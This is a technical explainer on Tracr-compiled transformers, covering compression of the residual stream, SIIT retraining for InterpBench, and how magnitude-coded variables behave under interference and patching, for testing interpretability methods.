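|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 |

The score is linear in *v*, with weight *k* and constant −*k*²/2, so a transformer's final linear layer can compute it for all classes at once. Without the constant, the score for *v* = 3 would be 3*k*, and the largest class would always have the highest score.

The correct class scores only 0.5 higher than its neighbours, so a softmax over the classes 0 to 9 would give class 3 a probability of about 40%. Multiplying the scores by 100, as Tracr does in its attention heads, makes the choice almost certain. The lead shrinks as *v* moves towards the midpoint between two classes. At *v* = 3.4, classes 3 and 4 score 5.7 and 5.6, which is still a clear choice after multiplying by 100. At *v* = 3.49, class 4 gets a probability of 27% even after multiplying.

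An attention head can use the same score if the query is a magnitude and the key is one-hot. The weight between *v* and the direction for *k* is *k*, and the weight between `one` and that direction is −*k*²/2. The head can then find position *v* without first converting *v* to one-hot form. A sorting network can therefore store the target position in a single dimension, as Lindner and colleagues' compressed network appeared to do.

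Tracr does not use this construction, which would not fit easily with the compiler's fallback to the beginning-of-sequence token. A correct match scores *v*²/2, which ranges from 0 to 40.5 for the digits 0 to 9, so no fixed score for the beginning-of-sequence token lies between a match and a near miss for every *v*. If no position matches exactly, the head attends to the one with the nearest value instead of returning the default.

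### Planting a packed code

None of Tracr's standard encodings produces a packed code, but a program can create one with a weighted sum. The library of programs that DeepMind (2022) published with the compiler contains the pattern in `pair_balance`, which subtracts two fractions with `LinearSequenceMap(opens, closes, 1, -1)`. The last two arguments are the weights. In the running example, one extra line is enough:

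`packed = numerical(LinearSequenceMap(is_x, frac_prevs, 1, 0.1))`

On the input x, a, c, x, `packed` is 1.1, 0.05, 0.033, 1.05. The whole part gives `is_x`, and ten times the remainder gives `frac_prevs`. The last MLP, which was previously idle, computes the sum, so the network still has four layers.

The weights 10 and 1 would be better if a later MLP has to unpack the variable. With the weights 1 and 0.1, the values for the fractions 1/4 and 1/3 are only 0.008 apart, and the MLP would return about 0.285 for a fraction of 1/3 under the bucket formula given earlier, which has a slope of 100. With the weights 10 and 1, the gap is ten times as wide and the result is exact.

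A planted code is a fair test only if the network contains no easier copy of the same information. Tracr keeps `is_x` and `frac_prevs` on their own directions until the end, so a method applied to the whole residual stream can find both variables without unpacking `packed`. The output of the last MLP contains only `packed`, so it is a better place to apply the method.

The program also cannot move `packed` to another position, because numerical averages accept only the values 0 and 1. To imitate an onion code, which holds several positions in one place, the program can use a separate head to copy `is_x` from each earlier position and then add the copies with different weights.

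Tracr's sorting program for sequences with repeated values already seems to contain a packed code. To break ties, it replaces each key *x* with *x* + *m* · *i*/*L*, where *i* is the position, *L* the maximum length and *m* a lower bound on the keys. With *m* = 1 and *L* = 5, the sequence 2, 4, 1, 2 gets the keys 2, 4.2, 1.4 and 2.6. The key 2.6 combines the value 2 with the position 3, as a packed code would.

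In the compiled weights, however, these keys are one-hot. The formula is an ordinary two-input function, not a `LinearSequenceMap`, so Tracr requires its output to be one-hot. The selector that compares the keys also requires one-hot inputs. With four possible tokens and five positions, the compiler creates 20 directions, one for each possible sum. At the last token in the example, the direction labelled 2.6 has activation 1, and no activation anywhere equals 2.6. Only the table of attention scores encodes the order of the sums, and the compiler fills in that table by comparing the labels.

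The program printed in Lindner and colleagues' paper uses a different formula, (*x* + *i* + *m*)/*L*, which gives the position the same weight as the key. For the sequence 2, 4, 1, 2, it produces 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 1.2, so the 4 ties with the second 2 and the 1 sorts after the first 2. The library's formula sorts this sequence correctly and matches the paper's description of the method, so it is the better ground truth.

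## Compressing a compiled model

A compiled network is easier to interpret than a trained one, for reasons unrelated to the program it runs. In the `frac_prevs` network, every variable has its own coordinate, and on the input x, a, c, x, 50 of the 70 numbers in the final residual stream are zero. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of a Tracr network's weights are also zero, that none of its features are in superposition, and that the task uses only a small part of the activations. When they plotted the output weights of the first MLP in several networks that compute `frac_prevs`, the compiled network's weights looked nothing like those of a normally trained one.

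An interpretability method could exploit all of this, for example by treating every non-zero coordinate as a variable. Lindner and colleagues therefore describe passing a test on a compiled network as a minimum requirement for a method, not a full validation.

### Rotating the residual stream

The mildest remedy is the random rotation mentioned earlier. The researcher picks a random matrix *R* that preserves lengths and angles, then multiplies everything the components write to the residual stream by *R* and everything they read from it by *R*ᵀ. Since *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix, every component gets the same inputs as before.

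Considering only the two computed variables, if the rotation sends `is_x` to the direction (0.6, 0.8) and `frac_prevs` to (−0.8, 0.6), then at the second "x", where the variables are 1 and 1/2, the two coordinates become 0.2 and 1.1. Neither coordinate equals the value of a variable, but the weighted sum 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.1 recovers the value of `is_x`, which is 1.

The rotation does not affect patching a whole component, and a linear probe can undo it with different weights. The variables are still at right angles to each other, and the idle layers are still idle. The hidden units of the MLPs also stay as the compiler built them, because ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a rotation there would change the computation. In a lookup table, each hidden unit still represents one value or one pair of values.

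### One projection for every layer

Lindner and colleagues also compressed the stream from *D* dimensions to a smaller number, *d*, using a matrix *W* with *D* rows and *d* columns. Each row gives the direction in the smaller stream that represents one of the compiler's labelled directions. A component's output passes through *W* before the network adds it to the stream, and the stream passes through *W*ᵀ before a component reads it. All layers share the same *W*. Training changes only *W* and leaves the compiled weights fixed.

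The training loss has two parts:

Loss = *L*(out) + *L*(layer), where *L*(layer) = Σᵢ ‖*h*ᵢ − *ĥ*ᵢ‖²

The first part compares the outputs of the compressed and compiled networks, using squared error for a numerical output and cross-entropy for a one-hot output. In the second part, *h*ᵢ is the output of layer *i* in the compiled network and *ĥ*ᵢ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. This part penalises a compressed network that computes the right answer in a different way. The two parts have equal weight, and other weightings gave similar results. Each run had 300,000 training steps and took one to four hours on two processor cores.

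Lindner and colleagues also considered a separate matrix for each layer, separate matrices for reading and writing, and training the other weights as well. These options would allow more realistic networks but would also make it easier for training to replace the original computation.

The shared matrix makes the effect of compression easy to write down. If *h* is the sum of everything that the components have written, in the compiler's own coordinates, the compressed stream holds *hW*, and a component that reads it receives *hWW*ᵀ. The compressed network is therefore the compiled network with one fixed matrix, *G* = *WW*ᵀ, in front of every component and before the output. The entry *G*ᵢⱼ is the overlap (the dot product) between the new directions of variables *i* and *j*. A component that reads variable *i* receives

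*G*ᵢᵢ*h*ᵢ + Σⱼ *G*ᵢⱼ*h*ⱼ, summed over all *j* other than *i*.

The first term is the variable itself, possibly rescaled. The second is interference from the other variables active at that position. The interference is zero everywhere only if *G* is the identity matrix, which is impossible when *d* is smaller than *D*. A good *W* confines the interference to places where it does little harm.

### What the compressed `frac_prevs` network keeps

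Lindner and colleagues compressed the 14-dimensional stream of `frac_prevs` to six dimensions without hurting the network's performance, but the error started to grow below six.

Lindner and colleagues examined the eight-dimensional version in detail. The three variables that matter most to the calculation, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly have their own dimensions. The directions for the tokens a, b and c are gone, since the program only needs to know whether a token is "x". The position directions overlap, and only one of them is active at a time. The researchers connect this overlap with earlier work on superposition, which found that networks tend to overlap features that are rarely active and do not occur together.

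For comparison, they reduced the stream to eight dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA did not separate useful variables from useless ones in this way, probably because a useless variable can vary more than a useful one. If the four tokens are equally likely and independent, and the sequence has four positions, the variance of `tokens:a` is 0.19, but the variance of `frac_prevs` is only about 0.10 because averaging smooths it. PCA would therefore give the unused token `tokens:a` more weight than the network's output, `frac_prevs`.

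Lindner and colleagues also found that `is_x` and `tokens:x`, which hold nearly the same information, share part of the space. Because of this overlap, patching the network can give a different result from making the same swap in the program, even when the unpatched network computes the right answer. Suppose a component reading `is_x` receives 0.7 from `is_x` and 0.3 from `tokens:x`, which add up to the correct value of 1 at an "x". If the first MLP's output is replaced with its output on an input that has a different token there, the 0.7 disappears but the 0.3 remains, because it comes from the input encoding. At the first position the network then outputs 0.3, while the same swap in the program gives 0.

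### Why overlap damages numbers more than one-hot values

Suppose `frac_prevs` is 0.5 and its direction has an overlap of 0.1 with another variable whose activation is 1. A component that reads `frac_prevs` receives 0.6. Nothing in that number distinguishes it from a true 0.6, so no later component can correct the error without also reading the interfering variable. The same overlap has different consequences for the other codes:

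| Code | Value | Correct reading | Reading with interference | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | fraction 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reciprocal, 1/(1 + *w*) | count 6 | 0.143 | 0.243 | 3 |
| Packed, *a* + 0.1*b* | 3 and 7 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3 and 8 |
| One-hot, ten values | 4 | 1 on "4", 0 elsewhere | at worst 0.9 on "4", 0.1 elsewhere | 4 |

The error in the first row can change an output completely. The earlier extension of `frac_prevs` outputs 1 where the fraction is above 0.6, and its only active bucket edge is at 7/12, or about 0.583. A reading of 0.6 is above that edge, so the network outputs 1 for a fraction of one half.

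Interference from a constant variable is less serious for an analyst. The variable `one` is 1 at every position, so an overlap of 0.1 with its direction adds 0.1 everywhere, and a probe with a constant term removes the shift. Tracr's MLPs cannot correct for it, because compression does not move the bucket edges that the compiler set.

Small errors in one-hot values are harmless only if a later step chooses one value over the others. An MLP that works as a lookup table carries the errors into its output. If it receives 0.9 on the correct value and 0.1 on a wrong one, it returns 0.9 times the right answer plus 0.1 times the wrong answer. An attention head that looks for a single position removes nearly all of the error, because Tracr multiplies its scores by 100. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 90 and 10, which give practically all the weight to the first position.

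The same multiplication makes averaging fragile. At the "a" in x, a, c, x, the head should give equal weight to the first two positions. If interference changes one of their scores from 1 to 0.99 before the multiplication, the weights become 0.73 and 0.27, and the output is 0.73 or 0.27 instead of 0.5. A difference of 0.001 still moves the output by 0.025. A compressed `frac_prevs` network that works well must therefore overlap its position directions so that the scores of the selected positions stay almost exactly equal.

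### How `target_pos` changed its code

Compression may turn a one-hot variable into a number, even though interference easily corrupts numbers. When Lindner and colleagues compressed the sorting program `sort_unique`, the resulting network appeared to store `target_pos`, the one-hot variable that tells the second attention head where to move each token, as a number in a single dimension.

The compressed network sorted with almost perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the compiled network stayed at about 0.8. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A value of 0.8 does not by itself prove that the computation changed. For example, if a layer output has four active directions of equal size and compression removes one that the program never uses, the similarity falls to 0.87.

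The more informative evidence is that Lindner and colleagues could trace the mismatch to `target_pos`. They write that the compiled model encodes this variable as a one-hot vector, and directly afterwards that the "compiled" model's new encoding uses a single dimension. The second statement makes sense only if "compiled" is a slip for "compressed", and their figure caption attributes the numerical encoding to the compressed model.

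A linear projection can produce such a switch without any change to the MLP that writes `target_pos`. Suppose *W* maps the one-hot directions for positions 0, 1 and 2 to the zero vector, a vector *u* and 2*u*, respectively. The MLP still writes a 1 on one of these directions, but in the compressed stream that 1 becomes 0, *u* or 2*u*, so the variable takes up one dimension instead of one for each position.

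The head that moves the tokens needs more than a single number, however. Each receiving position *k* must attend to the token whose target position *v* equals *k*. As explained earlier, a head that reads only a token's magnitude *v* always scores the largest or the smallest *v* highest. On the input 3, 1, 2, the target positions are 2, 0 and 1, so the middle position could never select the token 2, whose target is between the other two. The score *kv* − *k*²/2 does not help, because it requires the receiving position to hold *v*, and here the tokens being moved hold it.

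To sort three or more tokens, the head must therefore also read something else about each token. One candidate is already in the stream. On the way to the count, `selector_width` writes 1/(1 + *v*), and the score

−*v* − (*k* + 1)²/(1 + *v*)

is highest when *v* equals *k*. For *k* = 1, it is −4, −3 and −3.33 at *v* = 0, 1 and 2. The compiled head reads only the `target_pos` directions, but in a compressed network these can overlap with the direction that holds 1/(1 + *v*). Nobody has reported whether the compressed network uses this combination.

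Lindner and colleagues inferred the numerical code from the layer outputs and did not report a causal test. A direct test would swap the activations of two tokens along the suspected dimension. On the input 3, 1, 2, swapping the values for the tokens 3 and 1 should change the output from 1, 2, 3 to 3, 2, 1. If the output is anything else, that dimension holds only part of the target position, or none of it.

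They describe the result as a setback for adding compression to the compiler but also as an opportunity to study how gradient descent tends to represent a known variable, without reverse-engineering a whole network. They also suggest trying to predict which of a program's variables will overlap after compression, and trying to undo the overlap with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders.

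### Compression with a ReLU

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on two programs, one that reverses a sequence and one that sorts it, with five possible tokens and up to five positions. They added a ReLU, so a component reads ReLU(*hWW*ᵀ) instead of *hWW*ᵀ. The ReLU removes negative interference on a direction whose value should be zero, which is how toy models store more features than they have dimensions. They also gave the layer-matching loss 100 times the weight of the output loss.

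To measure superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders on the final layer's activations and computed the number of effective features:

*F* = exp(−Σᵢ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of the total activation that comes from latent *i*. Five latents with equal shares give *F* = 5, and a latent that is rarely or weakly active adds little to *F*. If *F* is larger than the number of dimensions, the network is in superposition by this definition.

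The compiled reversal network has 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, and the compiled sorting network has about 10 effective features. Bereska and colleagues found the same numbers in transformers of matching architecture that they trained from scratch on the same tasks. As compression reduced the dimensions towards these numbers, the ratio of effective features to dimensions rose from about 0.3 to 1. Further compression reduced the number of effective features in proportion to the dimensions, and eventually the networks failed at the task. Bereska and colleagues think the ratio did not rise above 1 because the features are not sparse, since these algorithms use the same ones on nearly every input.

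This is consistent with the overlap that Lindner and colleagues saw in `frac_prevs`, because they looked at all the compiler's labelled directions, including those that the program uses little or not at all, which contribute little to *F*. Bereska and colleagues caution that such counts depend on the autoencoder's settings and are generally safer for comparing networks than as absolute numbers, although they think the figures for these two tasks may be meaningful in themselves.

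*F* can also fall without any loss of information if compression switches a variable from one-hot to magnitude coding. For a variable with five equally common values, the switch should reduce its contribution from five latents to one. The fall in effective features below 12 or 10 could therefore come from lost features, variables that changed their code, or both. The experiment did not track the encoding of individual variables.

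The ReLU also corrects errors in numerical variables less well than in one-hot ones. It can reset an inactive direction from −0.1 to 0, but it leaves a fraction of 0.6 that should be 0.5 unchanged. If a variable can be negative, the ReLU sets all its negative values to 0. This would happen to the output of `pair_balance`, which is a difference between two fractions and ranges from −1 to 1. To compress a program with such a variable, a researcher would have to leave out the ReLU or add a constant to the variable first.

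### The ground truth after compression

Compression preserves some of the ground truth. It does not change the weights inside each component, so a head that the compiler built to average `is_x` still averages whatever it reads on the `is_x` direction. Since *W* is known, a researcher can calculate that reading exactly for any input.

After compression, the compiler's labels are hypotheses that the researcher has to check by running the compressed network and the program on the same inputs. If the value read from a variable's directions matches the program's value, the label still holds. If it differs but the program's value can be worked out from it, as may be the case for `target_pos`, the variable is still there and its code needs a new description. If it also depends on other variables, as in the example where `is_x` shares space with `tokens:x`, patching a component may no longer have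 the effect expected from the program. High task accuracy does not rule out either problem, as `sort_unique` shows. Neither does a low layer-matching loss, which sums over all layers and directions and can hide a large error in a single variable.

Compression also does little to make the rest of the network realistic. Gupta and colleagues object that it does not change the network's structure, and that components that are entirely zero stay that way. A method for finding circuits can therefore rule out the idle layers of `frac_prevs` without being good at finding circuits. Sun and Toneva needed 100 varied networks for each of their six hand-written programs and obtained them with the method of Gupta and colleagues, which trains a new transformer to follow the program instead of compressing the compiled one.

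## Retraining a network to follow the compiled program

Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer from random weights until its heads and MLPs respond to patching as the matching parts of the compiled network do. Gradient descent sets the weights, so they resemble those of an ordinary trained network, but the researcher still knows which component carries out which step of the program.

### Training on interventions

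Gupta and colleagues build on interchange intervention training (IIT), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. Before training, the researcher assigns each program variable to a component of the new network. For `frac_prevs`, the variable `is_x` goes to the first MLP and the final average goes to one head in the second attention layer.

Each training step uses two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*. The compiled network *P* runs on the base, except that one variable *V* takes the value it has on the source. The new network *N* also runs on the base, but the matching component *C* takes its output on the source. Training reduces the difference between the two results:

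Matching loss = ℓ(*N*(*b*; *C* ← *s*), *P*(*b*; *V* ← *s*))

Here ℓ is squared error or cross-entropy, as in compression. Suppose the base is x, a, c, x and the source is c, x, x, a. When the source's `is_x` (0, 1, 1, 0) replaces the base's, the compiled network outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. If the new network still outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 after the same swap, its first MLP does not yet carry `is_x`, and the loss is large.

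IIT also uses a behaviour loss, ℓ(*N*(*b*), *y*), which compares the unpatched output with the correct answer *y*. Neither loss involves patching components that have no counterpart in the program.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that computes 3*x* + 2 and a network that adds the outputs of three nodes. Suppose node A, the only one in the circuit, writes 3*x* + 2, node B writes *x*, and node C writes −*x*. On a base input of 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, which is correct. Patching A from a source input of 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, which matches the program after the same swap. Both losses are zero, but patching B from the same source gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, so a node outside the circuit affects the output.

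The matched node can also do too little. If A writes only *x* and B turns it into 3*x* + 2, both losses are again zero. Most of the computation then happens in a node that the answer key lists as unused.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a third loss, which patches an unmatched component *U* and requires the answer to stay the same:

Strictness loss = ℓ(*N*(*b*; *U* ← *s*), *y*)

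Patching B gives 8 in the first network and 14 in the second, instead of 5, so both now have a positive loss. The strictness loss still allows an unmatched component to write the same vector on every input, and it does not constrain the network on inputs that the training data does not cover.

The original algorithm updates the network's weights three times for each pair of inputs, once for each loss. Gupta and colleagues gave the matching and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and chose the strictness weight separately for each task. Most tasks needed a strictness weight between 0.4 and 1, but `frac_prevs` needed 10. In a sweep over four tasks, a value of about 0.5 worked best on average. Lower values let unmatched components affect the output, and higher values made the matched components less accurate. The random seed also affected the outcome, strongly for some tasks and hardly at all for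 others.

### The 86 networks of InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a set of 86 networks with known circuits. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection.

The remaining network performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, it has to continue with "Mary". Its specification is a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found by hand in the language model GPT-2 small. One step finds the repeated name, a second passes it on, and a third raises the scores of all the other names. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer of a six-layer network.

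The networks trained to follow the Tracr programs kept each step in its original layer but were larger than the compiled ones. They had more heads per layer, up to four, so that some heads had no role in the program. Each compiled head was matched to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and the internal dimension of the heads was halved. Most networks took between one and eight hours to train on one graphics processor.

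Two measures determine when training is finished. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of patches to matched components after which the new network gives the same output as the compiled one. Strict interchange intervention accuracy (SIIA) is the percentage of patches to unmatched components that leave the output unchanged. The 16 Tracr-based networks in the main evaluation reached 100% on both measures on held-out inputs. Many of the 69 networks that Gupta and colleagues added later fell slightly short, but none scored below 99.9% on IIA or 99.6% on SIIA.

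Most of the circuits are small. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* reports an average of 1.94 components per circuit across the 84 networks it covers, with a range from 1 to 10. Of the 163 components, 120 are MLPs and 43 are attention heads. Many of the tasks apply one function to each number separately, such as squaring it or taking its cosine, so they need no attention.

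Only three of InterpBench's 85 Tracr tasks have a numerical output: `frac_prevs`, the same task on longer sequences, and `pair_balance`. The others choose from a list of categories, which are sometimes numbers. A program with a categorical output can still contain a magnitude-coded variable, such as the 1/(1 + *w*) that Tracr's counting operation uses.

### Evidence of realism

Gupta and colleagues compared the retrained networks with "natural" networks, trained on the same tasks in the ordinary way. They first compared the weight histograms of `frac_prevs` networks using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. The divergence between the natural networks' weight histogram and that of the compiled networks was 6.87, compared with 0.16 for the SIIT networks and 0.12 for the IIT networks.

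However, a histogram doesn't show how the weights are arranged. Shuffling the entries of a weight matrix would leave its histogram unchanged but destroy the computation.

The second comparison used ACDC, an automatic circuit-finding method that removes a connection if patching it changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC at a range of thresholds, replaced each component it rejected with that component's average activation, and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, the correlation between these accuracies and those of the natural networks was 0.80 for the SIIT networks and 0.57 for the compiled networks.

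IIT scored higher still, at 0.86, probably because it leaves more components free. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences between IIT and SIIT too small to support strong claims. Even so, the comparison suggests that restricting the unmatched components could make the network somewhat less realistic, while leaving them free means the circuit is no longer known.

The retrained networks still differ from natural networks in other ways. Each InterpBench network performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues found that the SIIT networks had very small gradients, possibly because the networks were trained to 100% on both intervention accuracies. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, point out that networks retrained from Tracr inherit its architecture and so also lack the normalisation layers found in most language models.

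### What happens to the unmatched components

To check the circuits, Gupta and colleagues replaced the output of one component at a time and counted how often the network's answer changed. For numerical tasks, they counted a change only if the output moved by at least 0.05. They used three replacements: the component's output on another input, its average output, and zero. They also replaced all unmatched components at once and measured the remaining accuracy.

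| Test on unmatched components | `frac_prevs` | `pair_balance` | The 14 categorical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of one component, output from another input | 9% | 0% | up to 4% |
| Largest effect of one component, average output | 9% | 0% | up to 4% |
| Largest effect of one component, zero | 43% | 100% | up to 11% |
| Accuracy with all replaced by their averages | 0% | 53% | 63% to 100% |
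| Accuracy with all replaced by zero | 13% | 25% | 53% to 100% |

On the first test, the SIIT networks look much like the compiled ones. Many unmatched components had large effects in the IIT networks, so the strictness loss is reducing those effects in the SIIT networks.

The results for zero ablation are much worse, especially for numerical outputs. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but also note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The loss partly explains the worse results. A component that writes the same vector on every input passes the first two tests, since its average is that vector, but replacing its output with zero removes a contribution that the rest of the network relies on. A categorical output often stays correct because the right category can still have the highest score, while a numerical output shifts by whatever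 the component contributed.

For a magnitude-coded variable, such constants add an offset. If the unmatched components together add 0.3 to the direction that holds the output of `frac_prevs`, the matched head has to write the fraction minus 0.3. A researcher who reads only that head's output then finds −0.3 where the fraction is 0, and setting the head's output to zero makes the network return 0.3 instead of 0. A probe with a constant term removes the offset, as it does for constant interference in a compressed network.

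The threshold may explain why `frac_prevs` has an accuracy of 0% even though its individual components have small effects. Eight of the network's ten components (eight heads and two MLPs) are unmatched. Each could shift the output by just under 0.05 without counting as having an effect, and eight such shifts in the same direction would add up to almost 0.4.

The measured errors are about this size. Accuracy rose to 28.9% when Gupta and colleagues allowed errors up to 0.1, to 84.1% for errors up to 0.25, and to 98.9% for errors up to 0.5. The last figure means little, because a network that always output 1/2 would never be wrong by more than 0.5. Gupta and colleagues add that replacing many components at once can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use, and that this happens in ordinary trained networks too.

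The threshold also limits how precisely these tests can check a number. The fractions 1/5 and 1/6 differ by only 0.033, so on sequences of six or more tokens, a patch could change one into the other without the tests detecting it.

### Changes to the training

For the 69 later networks, Gupta and colleagues adopted changes that Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a co-author of InterpBench, had suggested. The first change sums the three losses and updates the weights once, so that training minimizes one function instead of alternating between three.

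The Adam optimiser scales each step using a running average of past squared gradients. At the usual decay rate of 0.999, this average reaches back about 1,000 steps, and a single update had worked less well. Reducing the rate to 0.9 shortens the average to about 10 steps, and the single update then worked. The learning rate also now falls steadily from 0.001 to 0.0002 during training.

The second change is to the strictness loss, which originally patched one unmatched component at a time. If two unmatched heads held the same information, a later MLP could learn to rely on whichever one was intact. The new version selects each unmatched component with 50% probability and patches all the selected ones together, so sometimes both heads are patched.

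This should also help with the small shifts that add up in `frac_prevs`, since training now penalises their sum. But for the later networks, Gupta and colleagues report only accuracy, IIA and SIIA, not the effect of replacing all unmatched components at once.

### Several circuits in one MLP

Anders and Garriga-Alonso made these changes while trying to build networks with polysemantic neurons, which are hidden units that respond to unrelated things. Natural networks have many such neurons, but a network that performs one small task is under little pressure to develop them. The researchers therefore trained several circuits into the same network and made the circuits share MLPs, though not attention heads.

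Four programs were written by hand. The first checks whether brackets balance, and the second checks whether a sequence has more opening than closing brackets. The third removes repeated neighbouring tokens, and the fourth removes every token that has already appeared. In a combined network, each input begins with an extra token that identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it.

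Patching that head can make the network perform the bracket task on a sequence of letters, for which the program has no answer. The researchers therefore replaced tokens from the wrong vocabulary with random tokens from the right one.

The training data includes balanced bracket sequences as well as sequences that fail in different ways. Almost all random sequences are unbalanced, so a network that always answers "unbalanced" on them is right about 99% of the time. Patches between two unbalanced sequences would rarely change the answer and would teach the network little about the intermediate steps.

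The bracket program would also make a useful test of magnitude coding. It adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one, and the running total has to end at zero without ever becoming negative. This total can take many values, and the training leaves the network free to store it in any way that works.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the networks but ran out of time to check whether the shared MLPs contained polysemantic neurons. They may not, because training could give each task its own hidden units. Anders and Garriga-Alonso also asked how to interpret a method's failure to find the expected variables in such a network, since either the method or the training could be at fault.

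### Later networks trained the same way

SIIT does not work for every program. Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 further programs from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection and kept only the 8 networks that passed their reconstruction check. They added these to existing InterpBench networks, for a total of 41. They needed many known circuits to train a graph neural network, which takes a network's components and connections as input, to recognise circuits in networks it had not seen. The selection may favour programs that are easy to learn, so success on the 41 is weaker evidence about the programs that failed.

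*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a new IOI network trained with the three losses. It has the same dimensions as the InterpBench version, with six layers of four heads each. After a search for suitable loss weights, training took 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The network was trained to have a known circuit so that researchers can count how many connections a method finds correctly and how many it misses.

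Anders and Garriga-Alonso also asked whether training could sharpen an existing circuit in a language model. In GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that patching a component of the published IOI circuit changed the answer in only 2.8% of cases on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) partly answers the question. It describes further training that concentrates GPT-2's IOI behaviour in a smaller circuit, then tests the published account by patching named heads. For the heads that suppress the repeated name, the share of patches that had the predicted result rose from 64.5% in the original model to 93.0% after training, compared with 73.5% in a control with matched task accuracy. For the heads that write the final answer, all three networks scored between 98.5% and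 99.5%, so this test could not distinguish them. The experiment makes the location of a variable clearer in a real language model, but the patches again replace the output of whole heads.

### What the training leaves open

The three losses fix where a variable is stored and how it affects the output, but not how it is encoded. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they constrain whole heads, not the parts inside them, so a trained head can carry out its step through where it attends, what information it moves, or both.

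One of InterpBench's tasks is a program that counts how often the current token occurs in the input. Tracr's head writes 1/(1 + *w*) for a count of *w*. A trained head could instead give each matching token a tenth of the weight it gives the beginning-of-sequence token and write 1/(1 + 0.1*w*). The counts 6 and 7 would then become 0.625 and 0.588, about twice as far apart as Tracr's 0.143 and 0.125. The next MLP can learn to decode either encoding, so both can achieve a low matching loss.

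The matching loss rules out some alternatives. Suppose the head writes the share of every token in the input, and the MLP looks up the share of the current token. This network answers correctly without patching. But if the current token is "a" in the base and "b" in the source, then after the swap the program returns the source's count of "b", while the network looks up the source's share of "a". The loss therefore forces the head's output to act as the count *w*, but allows any usable code for it.

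The consequences differ between variables:

- A variable with two values, such as `is_x`, is always a magnitude in one sense. If the MLP writes a vector *p* at an "x" and a vector *q* elsewhere, its output is *q* + `is_x` · (*p* − *q*), so the variable is a magnitude along *p* − *q* with a constant added.
- An average of such a variable is also a magnitude. A head that gives equal weight to all earlier positions writes *q* + *f* · (*p* − *q*) for a fraction *f*, multiplied by its own matrix.
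- A numerical output has to end up as a magnitude, because the final layer reads it from the residual stream with a fixed set of weights.
- A number that an MLP writes for a later component has no such restriction. Tracr's sorting program stores each token's target position in one-hot form, but a retrained MLP could write it as one number, as ten directions or as something in between.

The component can also write more information than the program's variable contains. The first MLP of `frac_prevs` could write a different vector for each of the tokens a, b and c, as long as the head ignores the differences. A probe could then recover the exact token from the MLP's output, even though the documented output is only `is_x`.

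In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, a language-model agent examined the retrained `frac_prevs` network and found that the first MLP's output vector has a different length for "x" than for other tokens. The agent concluded that the MLP detects "x" and proposed testing this by patching between the two kinds of token. The difference in length is consistent with a magnitude code, but any other encoding that uses vectors of unequal length would also produce it.

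Sun and Toneva's 600 retrained networks provide indirect evidence about whether variants of one program share a code. The variants have two to six layers and 32 to 2,048 dimensions. Sun and Toneva measured how well a linear map can turn the activations of one network into those of another. Their score is near 0 if a network's activations are almost always closer to those of a variant of the same program than to those of a variant of the other program, and near 1 if there is no such difference.

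Pairs of different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01, so variants of one program resemble each other more than they resemble variants of another. This could happen even if each variant stored its variables differently, because different programs also compute different intermediate values. A linear map can turn a one-hot variable into a magnitude but not the reverse, so running the comparison on one variable at a time, in both directions, would show whether the variants encode it the same way.

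Gupta and colleagues name training at the level of subspaces (sets of directions within a component's output) as future work. The idea reverses distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for such directions in an already trained network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as transforming an activation vector into separate subspaces, one for each variable of a proposed program and one for everything irrelevant. DAS then swaps a single subspace between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the program predicts.

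To train a magnitude code into a network, a researcher could choose a direction *u* of length 1 in advance and patch only the activation along it:

*h*(*b*) + [*u* · *h*(*s*) − *u* · *h*(*b*)] *u*

The matching loss would apply to this patch, and the strictness loss to a patch of everything else in the component's output. Together they would force the network to encode the variable along one direction. The network could still use a reciprocal code along *u*, so getting a proportional code would require another loss, such as (*u* · *h* − *v*)², where *v* is the program's value. None of the later projects described here reports this kind of training.

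## Testing probes on magnitude-coded variables

Retraining does not show how a component encodes its variable, so researchers usually use a probe to find out. A probe's score depends on the probe's form as well as on the activations, so they need to know what score each form gives on a known encoding. Lindner and colleagues proposed compiled networks for this purpose but trained no probes, and nobody appears to have published probe results for Tracr or InterpBench networks since. The expected scores for compiled networks therefore have to be calculated, and the experimental evidence comes from other networks.

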